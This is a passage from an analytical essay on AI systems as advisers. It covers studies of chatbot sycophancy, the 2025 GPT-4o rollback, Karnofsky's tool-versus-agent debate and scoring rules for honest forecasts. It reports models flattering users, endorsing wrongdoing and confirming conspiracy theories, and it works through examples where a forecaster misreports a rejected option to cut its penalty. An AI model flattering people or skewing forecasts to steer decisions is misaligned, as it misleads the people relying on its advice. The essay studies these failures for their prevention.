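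The 49% doesn't measure advice, because "Asking" includes requests for plain information and some advice falls under "Doing". For example, someone who asks for a message to end a relationship wants text written, but is also relying on the AI for what to say.

Sorting by topic gives a lower figure, though still a mixed one. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts "Practical Guidance" at 29%, the largest topic. The 6% mentioned earlier uses the narrowest definition. Anthropic counted only people seeking guidance on their own situation, among the roughly 639,000 conversations left after it filtered its sample for unique users. Even a share that small would be a lot of advice on a service the size of ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users when OpenAI published its study.

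People keep asking AI assistants for advice, although no company has given its assistant a complete formal statement of human values. *How People Use ChatGPT* concludes that the product creates economic value by supporting decisions, but the evidence is mainly how people use ChatGPT and how they rate its answers. People can like bad advice and keep coming back for it, so judging whether the advice is good requires some measure other than whether people like it.

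### What happened when ChatGPT flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was prone to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

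None of OpenAI's tests specifically measured sycophancy. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the users' reactions were positive. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had changed the model's standing instructions in response to the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. In a first explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

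OpenAI also admitted that it had not paid much attention to how many people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". It promised to start testing for sycophancy and to hold back future models that had behaviour problems, even if users rated them well.

Flattery was widespread in models other than the one in this incident. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other developers. They measured how often each model explicitly endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

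One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average. Another set contained 3,027 broader requests for advice. Human answers to these endorsed the asker's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so "48% more". This apparently means 48 percentage points, since the headline figure of 49% is about the average gap across the three sets of prompts.

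The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. When the models explicitly approved or disapproved of a statement, they endorsed it 47% of the time. A typical model took a clear position on only about 1,400 of the statements, so it endorsed roughly one in ten of the whole set, which is still a bad rate for an adviser.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how flattery affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels, read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, and rated how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to flatter or to be frank.

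| | Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | Imagined quarrel, "AI" or "human" author | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right, flattered compared with criticised | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

The people who received flattery also preferred it. They rated the quality of the responses 9 to 15% higher and, in the first and third experiments, were 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. Many described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". A company that used these ratings to choose between the two versions would have released the flattering one, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

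The second experiment is also evidence against relying on refusal. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI wrote all the replies. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and gave it lower ratings, but its replies changed their judgement just as much.

These results have limits. The experiments had no neutral condition because readers often took "neutral" replies as approval, so the results can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery and how much from criticism. The ratings measured what people intended to do about the quarrel, not what they did. The Reddit community, like the models, had only one side of each story.

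Still, the frank chatbot is relevant to the reply to the last objection. The researchers could set up a model to give either frank or flattering answers, so a model that flatters someone doesn't necessarily lack information about what most people would think of that person's behaviour.

Training can improve the behaviour as well. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, which Willison (2026) quotes, an automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic used these findings to make new training data, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance and also improved on other subjects. These figures are a company's measurements of its own product. The subjects with the highest rates are also ones where answers are especially hard to check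 against facts.

### Conversations that leave people worse off

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked through 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for kinds of harm that a user might not notice. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic.

Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could give her the false belief that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the trees. Or she could be short of time and let it write her public comment, which might not express her view. In the scoring formula, the first mistake affects the probabilities and the second affects the scores, while in the third she has both right but takes the wrong action. Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally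 disempowered" to the extent that any of the three happens.

A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For value judgements, "none" means the assistant helps users work out their own values, and "severe" means users systematically hand their moral judgement over to it. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, though this is not a very demanding test on a four-level scale.

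Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When moderate cases are included, the risk was highest where people ask for personal advice. The combined rate of all three kinds was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about health, and below 1% in those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

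In a few cases the harm was visible. Some people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then came back to say "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Others acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and most of them kept believing the theories. The study found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but it could only detect cases where the user returned to the same conversation and said something revealing.

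In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the ones with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it still sometimes chose the more disempowering one. The researchers add that people may simply like to defer, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself.

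This evidence mainly concerns Muehlhauser's first premise. Assistants without any formal theory of value give a great deal of advice, most of it apparently harmless and almost certainly useful to some of the hundreds of millions of people who receive it. So a formal theory isn't necessary for useful advice. The evidence can't show whether a far more capable advisor that searched for plans on its own would need one, because these assistants mostly help people choose among familiar options such as sending a text or taking a job.

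Training the system on people's ratings of its advice is the easiest substitute for a formal theory, but those ratings can be misleading. In April 2025, in the experiments and in the Claude conversations, people gave good ratings to advice that probably made them worse off. Waiting to see how the advice turned out might produce better ratings, but people still wouldn't know what would have happened under the option they turned down.

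### Forethought's instructions for an adviser

A developer can also describe good advice in words and train the model to follow the description. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) is a draft of such a description from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very capable AI. The author spent only a couple of days on the draft and calls its conclusions very tentative.

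The draft is meant for companies' documents on how their models should behave. It describes the assistant as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". The assistant should ask questions until it understands the situation, then give a recommendation if the user wants one. It should suggest options the user has overlooked and mention biases that anyone in the user's position might have. When a decision is unusually important, it should ask whether the user should make it alone, or so quickly.

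An advisor AI may also raise an ethical point the user didn't ask about if it does so openly, for instance by saying it will "flag" the point separately. It should disagree frankly and briefly. If the user goes ahead anyway, it should help unless its rules against causing harm forbid it.

To arrive at this text, the author wrote four test questions and compared the answers he or she hoped for with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini:

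- **The head of an AI company asks whether to pause development.** The safety team has noticed worrying behaviour in a new model but can't prove that it is deceptive, and two rivals are rumoured to be close behind. The author judged the assistants' answers "fairly bad". They analysed the competition in great detail, but they rarely questioned how the decision was being made or mentioned that everyone likes to think their own company is the careful one.
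- **A senator's aide asks which two or three health bills to prioritise.** The senator wants bills that can pass and that will please voters. A couple of the assistants mentioned that a bill on pandemic preparedness could do a great deal of good, though only in passing.
- **An OpenAI executive asks how to divide computing power between teams.** The assistants gave firm opinions about the details without asking whether one meeting was the right way to settle the question.
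- **A product manager at the bank Monzo wants a change of career.** The answers were acceptable, but the author wanted more curiosity about why the person was restless.

This comparison covers four prompts, and its one author already had a preferred answer to each, so it is weak evidence about which assistant gives the best advice. The fault the author noticed most often was that the assistants accepted the user's framing of the question and answered at length, even when they knew too little to be helpful. That fault is still plausible, since such an answer could look impressive and would probably earn a thumbs-up.

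The draft contains no formal theory of value. Under it, the model should raise a point if "a person with integrity" would feel obliged to mention it, which relies on what the model has absorbed from text about how such people behave. The draft also gives the assistant views of its own. In the author's ideal answer to the OpenAI executive, the assistant leans towards giving the AI safety team more computing power, and says openly that this is partly because of the possible benefits to society. Some executives would see that as honest advice and others as lobbying. Because the assistant discloses this reason, the executive can at least discount the recommendation.

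Under the draft's test, an assistant should challenge how a user has framed a decision if the user would thank it for doing so "either now or in hindsight." A user's immediate reaction can differ from their later one. Many of the participants who discussed their quarrels with a flattering chatbot would have thanked it immediately, and the people who regretted sending Claude's messages had presumably been pleased with them at first. Companies already collect immediate thanks with a button, but Forethought doesn't propose a way to collect thanks given in hindsight.

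## Whether a question-answerer can avoid becoming an advisor

Muehlhauser thought people could not avoid the problem of making an advisor safe by building a machine that answers questions and leaves the advice to them, because this plan would fail as soon as somebody asked the machine, "What ought we to do?"

If the system can answer that question, the system and the question together make up an advisor, and all his objections to advisors apply. If it can't, he wrote, "many of its answers are radically unsafe". People will still ask it how to cure a disease or stop a river from flooding a town, and it will reply with courses of action chosen without regard to what people value, which could easily do terrible harm.

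This argument is a dilemma, so it fails if either of its two possibilities is tolerable or if there is a third.

### How forecasts add up to a recommendation

Suppose the river town buys a system that refuses every ought-question but will forecast the results of any plan the council describes. The council could raise the levee, dig a channel to carry floodwater around the town, or buy farmland upstream and let the river spill over it. A flood would do $20 million of damage. For each plan, the council asks the system what it would cost and how likely a flood would then be over the next 20 years. The council multiplies that chance by $20 million to get the expected damage, then adds the plan's cost.

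| Plan | Cost | Chance of a flood | Cost plus expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the levee | $3.0 million | 5% | $4.0 million |
| Dig the channel | $2.0 million | 4% | $2.8 million |
| Buy the farmland | $3.4 million | 2% | $3.8 million |

The council digs the channel because that option's forecast scored best. It never asked what it ought to do, but it got a recommendation anyway by listing its options, asking the machine for a forecast of each, and scoring the forecasts by a single rule. An advisor makes the same calculation, except that here the machine supplies the probabilities and the council supplies the scores. A programmer could automate the procedure in a dozen lines of code, so refusing questions that contain "ought" achieves very little.

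Suppose the channel would cut through the yard of an old tannery and wash chromium into the town's wells. A new water supply would cost $2.5 million, bringing the channel's total to $5.3 million and making it the worst of the three plans. All the forecasts were accurate, but they left out the wells because the council had asked only about costs and floods. A human engineer would probably have mentioned the wells without being asked, because she knows the town also needs safe drinking water.

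The council could also ask, "What else would the channel do?" But the channel, like drug A, would have countless effects, and a system that gives a short answer has to judge which of them matter.

### Questions as a means to an end

There is a standard way to measure how much an answer matters to someone with a decision to make. It compares how well they can expect to do if they hear the answer before choosing with how well they can expect to do if they choose without it:

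value of asking = average result of choosing after the answer − average result of the best choice without it

Suppose the council had thought there was a 20% chance that the channel would poison the wells. Without asking, it would expect the channel to cost 2.8 + 0.2 × 2.5 = $3.3 million, so the channel would still be the cheapest plan. If it asks, there is an 80% chance it hears that the wells are safe and digs the channel for $2.8 million, and a 20% chance it hears that they aren't and buys the farmland for $3.8 million. Its expected cost is then 0.8 × 2.8 + 0.2 × 3.8 = $3.0 million, so the question is worth $300,000. A question about the colour of the soil is worth nothing, because no answer would change the plan.

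A system could use this formula to decide which effects to mention, but it would need to know the council's options and what the council cares about, just as an advisor would. So a question-answerer that tries to give helpful forecasts, not just accurate ones, has to do part of an advisor's job.

In his series *Beyond Questions & Answers* (2021), Gooen regards questions as tools for serving the asker's goals, and thinks that people often choose the wrong ones. He therefore distinguishes the best answer to a question from the best response to the person who asked it. One of his examples is "What's the best way to arrive at my dentist appointment today?" The best answer is a route. But if the dentist is ill and has cancelled the appointment, the best response is to say so and leave out the route. People often do this for each other. Someone who looks at your plate and asks "Are you gonna eat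 that?" is hoping to hear "Go ahead" rather than a plain "No".

Gooen concludes that questions stop making sense once people trust the answerer enough, because it would already have told them whatever they needed to know. He admits that this would take enormous predictive power and a deep understanding of people. He also expects that the answerer will sometimes judge something else to be more useful than the answer the asker wants. He thinks such cases will be a minority but may be especially important.

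One of his readers pointed out that a student in a large lecture often just wants a short clarification, and that a professor who stopped to work out what the student should have asked would only get in the way. That seems right for small questions. But a town that found out about its wells too late would probably want its next system to mention such things without being asked. Users may therefore push a question-answerer towards giving advice even if its designers don't.

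### Karnofsky's case for tool AI

In a long 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky argued that a machine could do nearly all of an advisor's work and still be safe, as long as it stopped before acting. A LessWrong reader reposted this part of the critique as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky called this kind of software a "tool" and contrasted it with an "agent". Both calculate which action would do best by some measure, given their data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the action, its likely effects and the other actions that scored well.

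Karnofsky wrote that almost all software already works as a tool or can easily be set up that way. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have only displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each. A tool may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. But Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone, because no part of the program is designed to get the user to do something.

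*Tools versus agents* illustrates the idea with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. It comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, while a tool would show both plans to people, who would presumably reject the first.

Karnofsky also answered three objections that people had put to him:

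- **A very capable AI will come from a program that rewrites its own code, and such a program will end up as an agent.** He doubted both claims. A tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool.
- **Scoring options takes data, and collecting data is already a kind of action.** A tool treats its data as fixed, he replied. If more data would help, it can tell people what to collect and why.
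- **People will build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals do.** He thought anyone that reckless would also ignore whatever theory of safe agents the Singularity Institute came up with, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

The last answer is the least satisfying, because people also have ordinary reasons to prefer agents. One commenter listed driverless cars, autopilots and trading programs, which are useful because they act faster or better than a person could.

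### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied the same year that most of the danger lies in the step that tools and agents share. The town council had three plans to compare, but a machine that invents plans has so many possibilities that it can examine only a tiny fraction of them. Even Google Maps doesn't check every possible route. The resulting plan therefore depends both on what the user asked for and on which plans the machine's search method produces most easily. The user sees only the top-ranked plan and perhaps a few runners-up.

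He used the Rubik's Cube to show how much a good search might involve. By his account, researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. They had to do original mathematics and write new software. A machine that outdid people at planning in general would need similar abilities before it displayed anything.

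Karnofsky sketched his tool as a short program in his 2011 exchange with Tallinn. The program loops through all possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky counted four parts that Karnofsky named without explaining: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, searching for plans and explaining the result. An agent would need at least the first three, so he thought building a tool takes much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

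Explaining the recommendation is also difficult. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A commenter on Karnofsky's argument made the same point with a parody of his program, in which the user enters the goal "peace on earth", the program recommends pressing Enter, and two years later no people are left.

If a designer tried to fix this by having the program pick the explanation that convinces people best, the program would be choosing its words for their effect on the listener, and Karnofsky's reason for not expecting deception would no longer hold.

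Yudkowsky did not claim that tools and agents are equally dangerous, and there is a good argument that they aren't. In a later exchange about oracles, one participant disagreed with the suggestion that an oracle is as much an agent as any other system once people act on its answers. An agent selects its outputs to bring about some result, so it would select different outputs if people planned to respond differently. An oracle that selects its answers only for their truth would give the same answer either way. If our council announced that it would never dig a channel costing more than $1 million, an honest forecaster would still put the cost at $2 million, but an agent trying to get the channel dug would have a reason to say $900,000.

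So Karnofsky seems right that leaving the last step to a person helps, as long as the program's design separates displaying a plan from any aim of getting it carried out. It helps less when the person can't judge the plan. Council members can think about a channel, and one of them may remember the tannery, but a search through millions of designs could return one unlike anything an engineer has built.

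### Plans that satisfy the request and do harm

In the other half of Muehlhauser's dilemma, the system can't answer ought-questions. One of his readers pointed out that its answers might be unsafe in two very different ways. They might carry only the risk of any new knowledge, in which case the system would just make people cleverer about a subject, or the much greater risk of a powerful AI with the wrong aims.

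Muehlhauser's argument depends on the greater risk, and the usual examples of it are plans that satisfy only the literal wording of a request, such as a cancer cure that kills all cellular life. A wide search for something that meets the request can produce such a plan without any malice, as did the search that flooded the village to keep the town dry.

The reader who had compared such a system to his everyday tools asked for an example of a disaster it could cause. Someone replied that the worst it could do was probably to misunderstand a request for a cake recipe and return a recipe for gray goo, a hypothetical swarm of microscopic machines that copy themselves until they consume everything. The gray goo recipe might look much like a cake recipe. Someone then suggested a nastier version, in which the recipe produces a real cake that later turns into gray goo.

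The reader who asked didn't believe that a gray goo recipe could look like a cake recipe, though he accepted that some recipes for terrible things look like recipes for good ones. He still expected safety tests to catch a machine's errors as well as they catch human ones.

This objection is reasonable, but it leaves out how much the tests rely on people having made the designs. Suppose a test catches 90% of harmful drugs and passes all the harmless ones. Human chemists, who try to avoid poisoning anyone, submit 1,000 drugs, of which 10 are harmful. The test passes one harmful drug and 990 harmless ones, so about 0.1% of the approved drugs are harmful.

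Suppose a machine searches for drugs that meet a medical target, with no other criteria. It also submits 1,000 drugs, but 900 of them are harmful. The same test approves 90 harmful drugs and 100 harmless ones, so 47% of the approved drugs are harmful. The test is as accurate as before, but it was never meant to be the main protection for patients, which had come from the chemists' choice of what to submit.

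The test might even get worse. Regulators look for the kinds of harm earlier drugs have caused, and they watch for as long as those harms usually take to appear. A drug unlike any earlier one might cause harm nobody has thought to look for, or harm that appears only after the trial has ended.

Nobody knows the real proportion of harmful designs, and it would vary a lot depending on where the machine searched. If it tried only small changes to existing drugs, its mistakes would probably resemble a chemist's, and the sceptical reader would be right. His objection is weakest for strange new designs, which are also the ones people would most want from a machine much cleverer than they are.

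### True answers that do harm

Even an answer with no hidden side effects can do harm. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom deliberately left out false information because how it does harm is mostly obvious. His categories therefore apply even to a question-answerer that never makes a mistake.

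Some of the hazards come from detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. The genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which may have killed more than 50 million people, was already public when Bostrom wrote, and DNA synthesis machines were getting better and easier to obtain. A general idea can also be hazardous. Once people knew that a fission bomb was possible, competent physicists could work out much of the rest.

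Bostrom also described attention hazards, in which someone points out which of many known facts is the most dangerous. An attacker has many ways to do harm and must work out which would work best. A defence ministry that asks "Where are we most vulnerable?" needs the same answer as its enemies, and a better answer would also help those enemies more.

A true answer can hurt someone even if nobody acts on it. Bostrom gives the example of a dying mother who may be about to hear that her son has been killed. The news would cause her terrible distress, though he allows that it might still be better for her to know, for instance because she may want to change her will. "Is my son alive?" is a plain factual question, but a kind person would think hard before answering it.

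Refusing to answer can also be dangerous. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. If a question-answerer answered a thousand chemistry questions and declined one, a poisoner would learn which topic to investigate.

Deliberate misuse is the simplest case. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that people can misuse an oracle or a tool even when it is otherwise safe. A system without goals of its own will work towards whatever goal the question contains. One of Muehlhauser's readers asked how such a system would answer "What would Cthulhu do?" Cthulhu is a monstrous god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, so a good enough answer would be a plan for causing great harm.

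Another reader worried that question-answerers would make expertise easy to get. Becoming an expert can take more than ten years, and few people want to spend that long learning how to do evil. But someone might build a question-answerer for good purposes, then give in to temptation one day and ask it a single evil question. The same reader thought that markets, governments and moral concerns would no longer guide research, and that technologies would arrive in whatever order computers could work them out.

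These dangers are real, but they don't show that a question-answerer needs a full account of human values. Libraries and chemistry teachers pose some of the same dangers, and societies limit those dangers with secrecy, licences and police. A machine that could give anyone an expert's answer in seconds would put far more strain on those controls. Still, the people who run it could decide who may use it and which subjects it will discuss. Those are ought-questions too, but people can answer them before they switch the machine on.

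### The possibility that the dilemma leaves out

Muehlhauser's two cases cover all systems, since any system either can or can't answer "What ought we to do?", but neither conclusion follows for every system.

A system might be able to answer questions about what people ought to do and still refuse them. If it knows that people care about their drinking water, it can mention the wells when the council asks about the channel, and leave the choice of plan to the council. The council could still use the forecasts to build an advisor, as it did before, but the forecasts would now be better.

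A system that can't answer ought-questions is dangerous in Muehlhauser's sense only if it returns courses of action, or designs that people will build. If it only returns a number for how strongly a drug binds to a protein, it isn't choosing a plan, so it can't choose one that disregards what people value. One reader objected at the time that nobody had shown that every combination of limits on such a system must fail.

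The dilemma is therefore strongest against the machine most people had in mind in 2012, which would answer any question better than any human could. It is much weaker against a system that answers only a restricted class of questions.

However, if that kind of system is allowed to answer "What would happen if we did this?", users can combine its forecasts into advice, with all the omissions that nearly poisoned the town's wells. If it isn't, it can't answer many of the most useful questions. Arbital's *Oracle* describes an extreme case, a machine that reports only whether a mathematical statement has a proof in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation for mathematics. Arbital says it might be possible to build a safe one, but "we can't see how to use that capability to save the world."

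Most restricted systems would be more practical than that. A drug company would pay well for a system that returned only binding strengths, though its chemists would still have to find out what else each drug does to a patient.

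## Why paying for accuracy differs from paying for good advice

A company that buys a system to predict binding strengths will want to reward it for accurate answers. Since at least 1950, statisticians and economists have studied how to pay human experts for accuracy. Their results may also apply to AI, because a system's training score works much like an expert's pay. The right payment depends on whether anyone will act on the forecast.

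### Forecasts that change nothing

In 1950 Glenn Brier published a way to score weather forecasts, now known as the quadratic score or Brier score. A forecaster reports a probability p that it will rain tomorrow. The penalty is (1 − p)² if it rains and p² if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.7 gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Suppose the forecaster really believes that the chance of rain is q. The average penalty for reporting p is then

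q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is zero if the forecaster reports q and positive for any other report. No report can change q(1 − q), so the forecaster does best by reporting q.

A scoring rule is *proper* if an honest report does at least as well on average as any other, and *strictly proper* if it does better than every other. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) points out that always paying the expert $5 is proper, though it gives the expert no reason to be accurate. Some natural-looking rules aren't proper. If a forecaster who reports a probability p of rain were penalized 1 − p after rain and p after a dry day, one who believed the probability was 0.7 would do best to report 1, for an average penalty of 0.3 instead of the 0.42 from an honest report.

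The derivation assumes that the forecaster cares only about getting the lowest average penalty. It also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect q, which is a safe assumption for rain.

The formula doesn't include the client's preferences, though it could. According to *Informational Substitutes* (2017), for any decision that depends on an outside event, there is a proper scoring rule that pays the expert whatever the best decision for the reported belief turns out to be worth. But a client who only wants an honest probability can use any strictly proper rule and apply her own preferences afterwards, so a farmer who wants rain and a bride who doesn't can buy the same forecast.

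The leftover term, q(1 − q), is the penalty that even an honest forecaster expects because the event is uncertain. It is 0.25 for an even chance, 0.09 for a chance of 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when the outcome is certain. This term does no harm as long as the forecaster cannot influence which event the client uses to set the penalty.

### Two projects and one false forecast

Suppose a client can carry out only one of two projects. Project A would succeed with probability 0.6 and project B with probability 0.1. She asks an expert who knows these probabilities for a forecast of each project and picks the one with the higher forecast. Once she sees whether it succeeded, she charges the expert the Brier penalty on that project's forecast.

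| | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Client picks | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest expert | 0.6 | 0.1 | A | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| Dishonest expert | 0 | 0.1 | B | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |

The expert faces no penalty for the false forecast about A, because the client never carries out A and nobody finds out how it would have gone. The client's chance of success falls from 60% to 10%. The expert prefers B only because its failure is easy to predict.

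Smaller lies can work too. The river town's forecasting system gave a 4% chance of a flood with the channel and a 2% chance with the farmland, so its average penalties would be about 0.038 and 0.020. If it reported 10% for the channel, the channel's cost plus expected damage would rise to $4.0 million. The council would buy the farmland at $3.8 million, and the system would roughly halve its penalty. (This would also have kept the chromium out of the wells, but only by luck.)

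The same problem arises when many experts bet against each other. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option, the client picks the one with the best forecast, and the organisers cancel all bets on the others. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company chooses between solar and wind power. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, and pays traders for improving on the previous forecast. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3.

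This trader knows that solar is worse than it looks, but can profit from that only if the company invests in solar. If the trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, cancels the solar bets and pays the trader nothing. If the trader also claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for the correction.

Othman and Sandholm were apparently the first to notice the problem, in 2010. They proved that no deterministic decision rule has a strictly proper scoring rule, as Chen and Kash (2011) report in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*. A decision rule is deterministic if the expert's forecasts always settle which option the client takes. An expert can then change the forecast for a rejected option, within limits, without changing the decision or the pay.

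A client might not mind this, as long as she gets the truth about the option she takes. Othman and Sandholm therefore also considered a weaker standard called "quasi-strictly proper". In Chen and Kash's version, an honest report must do at least as well as any other, and strictly better than any that misstates the probabilities for an option the client might take.

A symmetric scoring rule, such as Brier's, treats success and failure alike. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), no symmetric rule meets even this standard if the client always picks the option most likely to succeed. But Othman and Sandholm found an asymmetric rule that does. It pays 2p − p² if the chosen project succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is the reported probability of success.

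This is the Brier penalty plus a bonus of 1 for success, which gives the expert a reason to want what the client wants. The honest expert now expects −0.24 + 0.6 = 0.36, and the dishonest one −0.09 + 0.1 = 0.01. Any bonus above 0.3 would be enough for these two projects, but a rule that has to work for every pair of projects needs a bonus of at least 1.

### Choosing at random

Another remedy leaves the client's preferences out of the payment. A client may want honest forecasts of *every* option to be uniquely best, with an average score that doesn't depend on how likely she is to choose each one. Chen and colleagues proved that this is possible only if she chooses at random and gives every option some chance. She also has to divide the score for the option she takes by the probability she had of choosing it.

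Suppose the client takes the project with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. The penalty for the project with the lower forecast rarely applies, but it is then 20 times as large, so the expert's average penalty is the full amount for both forecasts. An honest expert expects a total penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, while an expert who reports 0 for A expects 0.6 + 0.09 = 0.69.

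Chen and colleagues compare the client to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for all the questions if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

To keep the forecasts honest, the client must sometimes take the worse project. In the example, this lowers her chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. She can reduce that loss by choosing at random less often, but the penalties in those rare cases then have to be larger. If she took the worse project one time in 1,000, she would have to multiply its penalty by 1,000. She also has to take B when it is drawn, even though A is better according to the forecasts she has just bought.

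With a single expert, some rules can leave an option out after certain forecasts, but Chen and colleagues show that such forecasts are exceptional.

Random choice is practical when a mistake does little harm. A drug company could test a few compounds at random, including some that its system rated as weak binders, and lose only some laboratory time. The river town could not reasonably breach the opposite bank one time in 20 to give its forecaster a reason to be honest. If it took that plan off the list, it would have no way to reward an honest forecast of the plan's effects.

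### Paying the expert in shares

If the client insists on always taking the best option, she can ask for a recommendation instead of a full set of forecasts. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out which payments then give the advisor an incentive to be honest.

In their model, the client has a finite list of at least two actions and assigns a utility, or numerical score, to each of finitely many outcomes. The expert recommends an action and forecasts its results. The client always follows the recommendation, sees what happens and pays according to the forecast and the outcome. Nobody learns what the other actions would have led to. A payment rule is proper if an honest recommendation with an honest forecast earns the expert at least as much on average as any other report, whatever the expert believes.

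Oesterheld and Conitzer first show how little of the forecast such a rule can secure. Take two forecasts for the recommended action, one true and one false, that give the same average utility. Under any proper rule, both earn the expert the same amount on average. (The theorem leaves out cases where the average equals the best or worst possible utility, and false forecasts that rule out something that could really happen.)

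Suppose our blood-pressure patient rates a bad cough at 60, a mild cough at 80 and no cough at 100. Drug A has a 30% chance of causing a bad cough and otherwise causes none, so its average rating is 88. An adviser who instead reported a 10% chance of a bad cough and a 40% chance of a mild one would be reporting the same average. No proper rule can pay the adviser more for the true report than for the false one, though the patient might well want to know which is true.

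The payment also has to take a particular form:

payment = n(m) × y − c(m)

Here m is the average utility the expert reports, y is the utility the client actually gets, and n(m) is never negative. Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret this as the expert buying n(m) shares in the client's project for a total price of c(m), where each share pays $1 per unit of utility. A rule is proper exactly when the client uses the same price schedule for every action and each further share costs at least as much as the last. The expert keeps buying until the next share costs more than it is worth, and the price at that point reveals the average utility the expert expects.

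In the two-project example, let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and let the price of shares rise steadily from zero, reaching 0.5 after one share and 1 after two. An expert who recommends A buys 1.2 shares, because the price then reaches 0.6. The shares cost 0.36 and pay 0.72 on average, so the expert gains 0.36. Recommending B would gain the expert only 0.01. The Brier penalty with its bonus gives the same figures because it is the same rule in another form.

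A client who wants only a recommendation can give the expert a fixed number of shares. The expert then profits most by giving the best recommendation, but has no reason to forecast accurately.

Chen and Kash had already given the formula 2my − m² for clients who compare more than two outcomes. They described it as quasi-strictly proper, but it can't be with more than two outcomes, because the forecast affects the payment only through its average. The two versions of the cough forecast would therefore earn the same payment.

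In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the client may also hold private evidence that the expert hasn't seen. A proper rule can include an ordinary Brier score for the expert's forecast of that evidence, because no recommendation can change evidence the client already has.

### Using several experts

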